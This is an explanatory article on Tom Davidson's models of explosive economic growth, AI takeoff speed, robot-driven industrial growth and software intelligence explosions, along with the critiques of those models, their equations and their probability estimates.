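# Tom Davidson's models of explosive growth, AI takeoff speed and AI-enabled power grabs

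## Why does Tom Davidson think AI could make the economy grow ten times faster?

Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, a research group that studies how very capable AI would affect society. He builds quantitative models of how fast the economy and AI could advance once machines can do human work, and of how a small group could use such machines to seize power. He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford and worked as a data scientist before joining Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, before moving to Forethought. He has also sat on the board of Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff include some of his critics.

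One of his earliest models concerns explosive growth. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Davidson calls growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year, at which point output doubles every 2.6 years instead of every 23. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a summary for general readers, Davidson writes that at this pace the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. He adds that growth this fast would not necessarily be good.

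### The case from history and from growth theory

Davidson's full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), starts from two historical records with conflicting implications for future growth. Income per head in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years. But over the past ten thousand years, growth in world output has accelerated. Its annual rate took some six thousand years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few centuries to reach 3%.

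Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the long record of growth, and the resulting model puts the first year of explosive growth at around 2043. Davidson does not rely on that date, because the same model implies that growth should already have been 7% in 2020, about double the real figure. When he built a variant tied to current growth, the median date moved to 2082. Its 80% range, from 2035 to 2870, is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The data before 1500 are also so poor that a single slow jump around the industrial revolution would fit them. So he concludes from the history only that people who do not know why growth sped up before cannot rule out its speeding up again.

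His next argument offers a reason why growth sped up. For most of history, new farming techniques meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more new techniques. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop. It broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the leading economies soon stopped accelerating. AI that could do research and other work as well as a person would restore the loop, because wealth and better designs would yield more AI workers, who would have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the historical half of this argument by comparing five regions that had lost contact with one another about ten thousand years ago. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial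 population, which is suggestive, though five regions is a small sample.

Davidson's remaining argument relies on standard growth models rather than ancient history. In these models, adding machines brings diminishing returns when the number of workers stays fixed. If a billion excellent laptops went to the workers who would gain most from them, then another billion, and so on, the eleventh billion would add almost nothing because nobody would be left to use them. If some of the machines could use the laptops, that limit would go away. Davidson took models that economists had designed to explain the steady growth of the last century, changed only the assumption about whether capital can replace labour, and found that many of them then produce explosive growth.

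### The equation

The models he trusts most belong to a family that economists call semi-endogenous. In these models research effort produces new ideas, and ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. He gives the family about a 75% chance of being the right explanation of modern growth. Its core is one line:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it improves per year. L is the number of researchers, human or artificial. The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ, usually 1 or a little less, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a larger β, each further 1% improvement takes more effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β).

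Suppose first that the number of researchers grows at a fixed rate n. Adding researchers speeds up technological progress, while new ideas becoming harder to find slows it down. These effects balance when technology grows at a rate of λn/β. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated figures from US data equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 3.1. With these values, technology improves by 1.3% a year if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, but by only 0.3% if it grows by 1%. Davidson expects a similar slowdown if AI does not arrive, because the United Nations projects much slower population growth this century.

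If each advance in technology yields more AI workers, so that the number of researchers rises in proportion to technology, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β) and keeps rising whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, every doubling of technology makes progress about 40% faster. But with Bloom's 3.1 for β, the best-known estimate for the whole economy, every doubling cuts the rate of progress by more than three quarters, so growth slows in the simplest version of the loop.

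The argument still works because AI workers also produce goods, and the economy can reinvest the proceeds in more AI workers. Suppose output is A × L^α, where A is technology, L is the workforce, and α is less than 1 because land and other fixed inputs also matter. If the workforce grows in proportion to output, L rises as A^(1/(1−α)). In his own examples, Davidson gives fixed inputs a weight of 0.1, so α is 0.9 and the workforce rises as the tenth power of technology. A 10% improvement in technology then supports 2.6 times as many workers, and the rate of progress nearly doubles despite Bloom's steep β.

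Growth accelerates in this model as long as α exceeds 1 − λ/β, or about 0.68. (His later work on AI software uses the same ratio, λ/β, and calls it r.) The result therefore depends largely on how close output would come to doubling if you doubled all the workers and machines on Earth but not the land. The model also assumes that the workforce adjusts to higher output at once, which favours faster growth, since real data centres and factories take time to build.

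In 2021, Davidson gave at least a 10% chance to AI driving explosive growth by 2100. He based this on a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. He gave at least a 25% chance to the opposite outcome, in which growth is so slow by 2100 that the economy takes about 50 years to double. These were cautious lower bounds, and his central estimates, which he called unstable, were 25% to 30% for explosive growth and about 40% for the slowdown. Economists were far more conservative. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100, though Davidson points out that nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

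### What stays slow

The most influential objection concerns bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks that nobody can expand quickly and that limit the gain from expanding everything else. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese very quickly, but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, so production can go no faster than that person works. He thinks bottlenecks are probably why a century of automation has not raised growth. They are also why he distinguishes sharply between automating most tasks and automating all of them.

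Benjamin Jones, an economist who had co-written the leading paper on this idea, reviewed the study for Open Philanthropy. His review, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, found 30% growth very unlikely. Jones uses farming to show what happens when a sector becomes very productive. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. When something becomes abundant, its price collapses and spending shifts toward things that are still hard to do, such as crossing town or mending a broken limb. Jones notes that self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a thousand more of them would not get anyone across town sooner. Research has slow steps too. If testing an AI's theories requires a bigger particle collider, progress has to wait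 until it is built.

Jones also objected that the move from 0.3% to 3% is a tenfold rise only if ancient growth was 0.3%. Had it been close to zero, the same reasoning would justify predicting a hundredfold rise, or an infinite one. Davidson partly agreed, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to wrongly dismiss 3% growth. Jones also expected the owners of old equipment, and professionals such as doctors and lawyers, to resist being replaced. Davidson agreed that they could cause long delays but doubted that they could do so everywhere. He argued that a single region that allowed automation would grow faster than the rest until others copied it or it made up most of the world economy.

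Jones and Davidson disagree about how much the economy would grow if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive and did nothing for the other half. Jones calculated that income per head would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. The gap comes largely from how much the slow tasks hold back the fast ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson used a value of two thirds. His formula would give Jones's 50% with a value of about 0.37, which means that tasks are much poorer substitutes for one another. His formula also assumes that workers stay in their current tasks. If everyone whose task AI took over moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise eightfold with an elasticity of two thirds.

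A fourfold rise is limited, but spread evenly over five years it would exceed the 30% growth threshold every year. Davidson and Jones were closer on this point than their opening positions suggest. Growth of 30% a year for a century would multiply income 250 billion times, but Jones wrote that a limited period of it, such as a decade, seemed more plausible to him.

### A second review, and the search for early signs

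Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), working at Epoch AI, examined the same question in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and were more favourable to the idea of explosive growth than Davidson had been. Their work was not fully independent of his, since Open Philanthropy funded it and Davidson commented on it. They rederive the 0.68 threshold and judge that real economies are well above it. They then consider what happens if technology stays fixed and AI workers accumulate as machines do.

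In that model, growth passes 30% if an AI worker is cheap enough relative to the share of income the economy saves. Matching one worker takes about $15,000 of hardware at 2023 prices, based on one common estimate of the brain's computing power, and a savings rate of 20% is then enough. If the brain's computing power is ten times higher, the economy would have to save all its income to reach the same growth. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by at least that much, so the result depends heavily on which estimate is right, though Erdil and Besiroglu note that falling hardware prices would gradually lower the savings rate required.

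They also consider automation that stops at 90% of tasks. With an elasticity of one half, output still rises a hundredfold. That figure assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

They also consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation, and AI too unreliable to deploy unsupervised. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth on its own, partly because the rewards for defecting would be so large. Britain, for example, once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got around the bans. They still give the objections considerable weight when taken together, and conclude that widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 are about as likely as not.

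One of their replies is that if slow tasks hold back fast ones, the last tasks AI takes over are worth far more than the early ones, because automating them removes the final bottlenecks. Automation at a steady pace would then produce little extra growth for years and a great deal at the end, which matters for how to read today's statistics.

The economist William Nordhaus had already looked for early signs of explosive growth in US data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests found no movement toward it, and the other two found movement too slow to produce it before about 2100. These tests cannot show what would happen once AI does nearly every job, including research, but they are evidence about timing. Because of them, Davidson in 2021 lowered his odds of explosive growth before 2040 and left his odds for later decades roughly unchanged.

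### Robots that build robots

Most of the tasks Jones considers hard to automate are physical, and the 2021 study barely covers how machines would come to do them. Davidson and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar try to explain this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They expect physical growth to take off later and more slowly than progress in AI. One reason is that data on physical work is expensive to collect. Another is that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas building millions of humanoid robots takes years.

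In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI coaches them in real time and reorganises whole factories around what it learns. This gives a one-off gain of roughly tenfold, so the stage has no doubling time. The estimate multiplies three guesses: 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms, and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs. The first two draw on studies of how much output varies between workers and between firms. The worker figure assumes that coaching can raise the average person to about the level of the best in seven hundred, which those studies don't show.

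In the second stage, robots take over the physical work from people and build more robots and factories. The authors estimate that the robot population would first double in about a year, though one line of their appendix says "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The authors reach the one-year figure in two ways.

Their preferred method estimates how quickly factories could make more factories. In 2022, US manufacturing added value worth a little under half of its stock of buildings and equipment, so if it had made only more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Superhuman management might shorten that by a factor of two to four. Other adjustments, such as allowing for the time a complex plant takes to build, lengthen it. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

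Their alternative is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock at twice the normal pace does the work of six labourers, worth $240,000 a year, and costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But robots are priced at that level today partly because factory owners spread the cost of their factories over many years. A robot population that doubles in months would need new factories at once, and including their cost brings the estimate back to around a year.

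Later work at Forethought gives the same number. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, July 2026) interviews Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, who worked from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Forethought summarises his result as roughly annual doubling if labour were free, even under heavy regulation. His method is better than looking at manufacturing alone, because a robot economy also needs mines and power stations. But his result is not a wholly independent check, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory calculation.

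From there growth should speed up, because goods get cheaper as producers gain experience making them. Based on other industries, the authors expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. In a middle case of three, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the population would double infinitely many times within six years, so physical limits must break the pattern before then.

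They base their upper limit on biology, treating days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines able to rebuild an economy, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This speed belongs to a third stage, nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble almost anything. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling. Animals show that matter can copy itself that quickly, but not that anyone can design a machine that does so and also builds cars.

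The note treats energy as the firmest physical limit. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots if each used as little power as a human body. The authors worry less about raw materials, because past predictions of a crippling shortage have failed and the human body is built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They concede one large uncertainty, which is that some essential kind of industrial plant or machine might have no substitute and get cheaper more slowly than robots do. It would then limit how fast everything else could grow, as in Jones's objection.

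Even if the robot population grows fast, world output won't immediately grow as fast. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that there will at first be far too few robots, relative to human workers, to raise the total much. Regulation and the speed at which workers adapt could slow even the coaching stage, and a society could choose never to automate physical work completely. But Davidson and Hadshar expect pressure to automate, because cheap physical labour could bring material comfort to everyone and rival states will want the weapons it can build.

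## How long would it take to go from useful AI to AI that can do all cognitive work?

The growth models and the robot estimates both start from AI that can already do most of what people do. In his next large project, Davidson studied how much warning the world would get before such AI arrives. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

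Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from switching a task to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving could take AI past 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Davidson uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

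He estimates the length of takeoff as you would estimate a journey time, by dividing a distance by a speed.

### The distance

Davidson measures this distance by the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he finds anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

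Davidson's approach builds on the biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of the time. Davidson's median estimate is 10^36 FLOP, when the largest training run he cites had used about 3 × 10^24. Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates. Davidson's main changes were to make their progress depend on research spending and to let AI do part of the research before it reaches human level. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas.

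Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for a gap of four OOMs is thin. Some of it comes from scaling up language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might take AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. Together, those jumps would multiply training computation by 90,000, or about five OOMs.

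Comparisons of brain size suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship held far beyond the data, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger would also need about ten times as much training data, so crossing the gap would take two OOMs more training compute. A comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains have about a third as many synapses as ours, gives a gap of roughly one OOM.

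Task length, by contrast, suggests a larger gap. AI might learn a fifth of all tasks from examples that take ten seconds each, but need practice on month-long projects to learn the rest. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude.

The brain comparisons are the weakest of these, because they put intelligence on a single scale, when machines are much better at some tasks than at others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, with methods that are far from able to automate everything. AI could automate 20% of cognitive work in the same way. But it is hard to hand over a fifth of a job when one person does all of it and keeps the full context in their head. Unless firms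 have decades to reorganise, AI may need to be nearly as capable to do part of a job usefully as to do all of it.

### The speed

Effective compute in the largest training run is software efficiency times computation per dollar times dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add up. Davidson expects investment to climb once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value, which in his model happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years. Computation per dollar also doubles every three years at first, and software efficiency doubles in a little over two. Davidson also assumes that the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling, which speeds up growth a lot, but only briefly.

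If the rising share covers one of the four OOMs, the other sources of growth have to cover the remaining three. Together they supply about 0.4 OOMs a year, so this would take nearly eight years. Takeoff would last about that long if companies only ever used their AI for demonstrations.

The Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI coded and put online for anyone to adjust, adds the work that AI does. At each step, the model multiplies the three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then converts that into the share of tasks AI can do. In the best-guess version, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for 100%. AI then does that share of the work in chip research, software research and the rest of the economy. Better chips, better software and a richer economy make the next training run larger, so AI takes over more tasks.

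How much does automating a share of tasks add? Say AI takes over half of them. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour. If AI merely keeps pace on its own tasks, output doubles. In general, automating a share x multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x). But there will soon be far more AI workers than people, which raises output further until the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. With unlimited AI, the multiplier is

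1/(1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ expresses the elasticity of substitution on another scale. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, equivalent to the elasticity of two thirds he used against Jones. The exponent is then 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, automating 20% by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64.

The same formula applies to research, with research done per year in place of output. In the full model, machines and equipment also do some tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

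### From eight years to three

When Davidson replaced the simple calculation with a more detailed account of human investment, his estimate of takeoff time rose from eight years to twelve. Adding AI's own work reduced the estimate to five years.

He then ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range he thought plausible. The median result was about three years. Part of the drop came from discarding combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which he thought was plainly false at the time. That reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The rest came from simulations in which AI research is easier to automate than other work. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, he suggested that AI able to do 20% of tasks in the wider economy might already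 do 40% or 50% of those in AI research. He estimated that automating 40% of the research would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, AI software and chip research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI software and chip research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

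Davidson's own range is wider than the model's because he made rough adjustments for things the model omits. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability. He also lengthened takeoff in general by about 30%, since companies need time to gather data, start using AI in their research and move staff to new jobs.

Davidson expects the next step, from AGI to AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, to take less than a year unless people choose to slow down. His report illustrates why with an example. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If ideas are a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI arrives, it takes four million. But a tenth of the computers that had just trained an AGI could run about 100 million copies of it, which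 would do that much work in about two weeks. Davidson allows a month. The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without waiting for experiments to finish, and he lists slow experiments and long training runs among the things that could make it wrong.

### Gradual but fast

Before Davidson's report, the debate over takeoff was largely about whether it would be gradual or abrupt. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI would improve continuously, so that slightly weaker systems would change the world before the strongest ones arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected a much more abrupt takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts one of his replies, that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once you know what to plot, even if it didn't look smooth at the time. The essay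 also says that the slower you expect takeoff to be, the more you should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

Like Christiano, Davidson expects takeoff to be continuous. He gives only about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human level (more than ten years of progress arriving at once). But he argues that continuous progress can still be very fast. Between the 20% and 100% marks, he expects effective compute in the largest training run to grow more than fivefold a year, and perhaps a hundredfold. At the lower rate, a gap of four OOMs takes nearly six years to cross. At the higher rate it takes two years, and a gap of two OOMs takes one. Even assuming no discontinuities, he gives about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year and 60% to one of under five years. Many plans that depend on a gradual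 takeoff would need longer than that.

The best historical evidence against Davidson's view comes from board games. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson includes this in his strongest case for a slow takeoff and calls it a very important topic for further work. He replies that the range of ability among paid professionals is narrower than the range from beginner to champion, and that nobody had AI to speed up the research on those games.

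### What the model takes for granted

Some of the model's results come from convenient choices in its code. For example, if you raise Davidson's estimate of the training needed for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and leave the 20% mark unchanged, AI reaches 6% of tasks about two and a half years earlier in the model. Learning that the hardest tasks need more training would give you no reason to expect that.

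This happens because the code spaces out the easiest tasks in proportion to the gap between 20% and 100%. Widening that gap by three OOMs lowers the requirement for the first 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, so investors ramp up spending sooner. If the requirements for the early tasks are held fixed, takeoff in this example lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Proportional spacing has some justification, since tasks that bunch together above 20% may well bunch together below it. But Davidson expected the gap from 1% to 20% to be at least about as wide as the gap from 20% to 100%, and the code makes it at most half as wide.

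A similar problem affects one of his main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner. The reasoning is that a wide gap brings useful AI early, and useful AI then speeds up research. The model gives this result if you widen the gap and change nothing else. In reality, whatever makes takeoff slow might also make early AI less helpful to researchers. If you widen the gap to seven orders of magnitude in the model, make research bottlenecks more severe and don't let AI compensate for less training by thinking longer, AGI arrives later.

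The model's largest assumption is that the methods of 2020 could have produced AGI with enough computation, so better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of computation can replace, the model cannot represent that. The model also leaves out training data, which could lengthen takeoff if good data is slow to collect. It treats the tasks of 2020 as a fixed list, although automation tends to create new ones. Davidson suggests adjusting the inputs to allow for new tasks, but that requires forecasting which ones will be hard for AI, which is much of what the model is meant to do.

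Deployment delays matter less to his headline figure, because it measures what AI could do rather than what firms use it for. If AI does what people want, he expects actual use to spread far more slowly. Going from AI doing 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% might take about ten years, because of ordinary delays, caution, and resistance from workers and organisations that stand to lose. He expects much shorter delays within AI research, since a company can use a new system internally without persuading customers or regulators.

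### Later models and earlier dates

Davidson has used very different methods to forecast when AGI will arrive. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, and gave a central estimate of 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. Its method largely ignores what AI systems can do. Epoch AI explains that the method treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success. Decades of failure since the field began in 1956 therefore keep the estimate low. Davidson's growth study of the same year also drew on other evidence, and put the chance by 2100 at more than 30%.

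The 2023 Monte Carlo analysis gave a median date for AGI of 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gives with the same training requirements. The largest reason is that AI speeds up research before it reaches human level. Another is that AI can make up for less training by thinking longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. At the time, Davidson thought AGI was unlikely by 2030. But the date was very sensitive to the training requirement. When he lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2034.

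Since then, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that Davidson's model gave 2040 with his preferred settings and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The model's structure is unchanged, so the shift of about a decade comes from its inputs.

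Two later models keep parts of Davidson's design. One, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), keeps his computation-based account of AI progress and his semi-endogenous growth model. It replaces the sudden "wake-up", which Davidson had called a hacky assumption, by calculating investment within the model and making it costly to change quickly. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, departs further from Davidson's model. It keeps effective compute and the feedback from AI to AI research, but drops the comparison with the brain. Instead it extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the organisation METR. It also replaces Davidson's single scale of automated tasks with two skills, coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. These changes make the model easier to check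 against current systems, but it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which Davidson tried to model in some form. Partly because of these omissions, Eli Lifland, one of its developers, puts the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

### Three loops with different delays

Davidson's 2023 model combines software, chips and spending in one calculation. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate these because some ways AI can improve AI take much longer than others. They describe three feedback loops and expect AI to automate them one after another, starting with the fastest.

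In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. The main delay is training a new leading system, which takes about three months. Improvements made after training take much less time. All of this work happens on computers that AI companies already control, and they can generate the data they need to automate it.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. The design and research work is also harder to automate, because specialists outside the AI companies pass much of the expertise to one another, and testing an idea often requires building something.

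The chip production loop also needs robots to mine the materials and to build and run the factories. A new chip factory takes years to build.

If the software feedback loop is strong enough, AI could improve explosively before the chip technology and chip production loops have had time to matter. If it is too weak, the explosion could still come later and less suddenly, once AI is also designing or building chips. The authors think software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits, with about six more from chip technology and five from chip production on Earth.

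They also estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the work. Leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, they put it at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% when chip production is added. The last figure is the highest because chip production includes robots that build more robots, the same process that drives growth in Davidson and Hadshar's note on industry.

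## Could AI research speed itself up without more chips?

Davidson thinks there is a roughly even chance that software progress would keep getting faster if AI systems did all the research at an AI company and the company never got another chip. This acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion (SIE).

Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that a software intelligence explosion (SIE) could happen in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their argument starts from ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), meaning AI that can fully replace the human researchers at an AI company. An SIE would weaken most proposals for governing AI, because they rely on tracking chips.

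### Diminishing returns against a growing workforce

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead needs only three papers, and the number keeps growing by half each time, it takes 1.5 months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this means efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

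These scenarios differ in the returns to software R&D, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion. Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1, but a lower r can still allow fast progress for a while. For example, if r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month, it improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

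The value of r applies to research by humans as well as by AI, so it can be estimated from the record of human research. Epoch AI compared the efficiency of training image-recognition systems with the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for improvements that efficiency figures miss, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would no longer be growing, and called an explosion "at least decently likely".

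### From 1.4 to 1.2

About four months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this range into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it five times.

| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 | Measured |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 | Small experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, studies of human productivity by 2.5; they use 2 |
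| Improvements made after training | 4 | Guess |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Guess |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | 1.2 | Extrapolation from a guessed limit |

The hardware-scale step adjusts for researchers' access to ever larger computers, since each new scale may have brought its own easy discoveries. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, against nine months in Epoch's analysis. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16. They assume that hardware scale explains the whole difference between the two measured doubling times.

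For the last step, they assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches them. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then lower r by about 0.5.

So only the starting figure is a direct measurement of r, and it comes from image recognition. The adjustments raise it almost threefold and then cut it by a factor of more than three. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

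### The median case

Their model is the growth equation from Davidson's 2021 study, with research effort split into thinking and computing:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β), where R = L^α C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, L is the amount of AI labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and a sets the scale. C stays fixed, while L grows in proportion to S because better software makes it possible to run more or better AI researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα−β), so r is λα/β. The median inputs are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2.

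Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much ASARA would speed up research at the start. They define it as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Estimates from five AI researchers implied that software progress would be 10 times faster, or 28 times if they considered each source of speed separately. The equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found many of the easy improvements.

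They assume that software doubled every three months before ASARA, counting as a doubling any change as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to about 11 days. Each doubling then takes

2^(0.3(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last, which is 0.966 when r is 1.2. But r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. It therefore drops below 1 after one sixth of the doublings, and from then on progress slows.

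The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. A human brain uses perhaps 10^24 operations to learn what an expert knows, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28. Matching the brain would cut that by about four OOMs. They add another four to ten for factors such as better teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. Allowing for uncertainty in the first figure, they get a range of 6 to 16 OOMs, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

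Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. This puts the median ceiling 88 doublings away. Acceleration lasts for about 15 of those doublings and shortens the doubling time only from 11 days to about 9 (our calculation). In the median case, nearly all the speed therefore comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mostly keeps progress from slowing down.

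Davidson and Houlden drew each input at random from its range and counted how often software alone produced several years of progress in a short time.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

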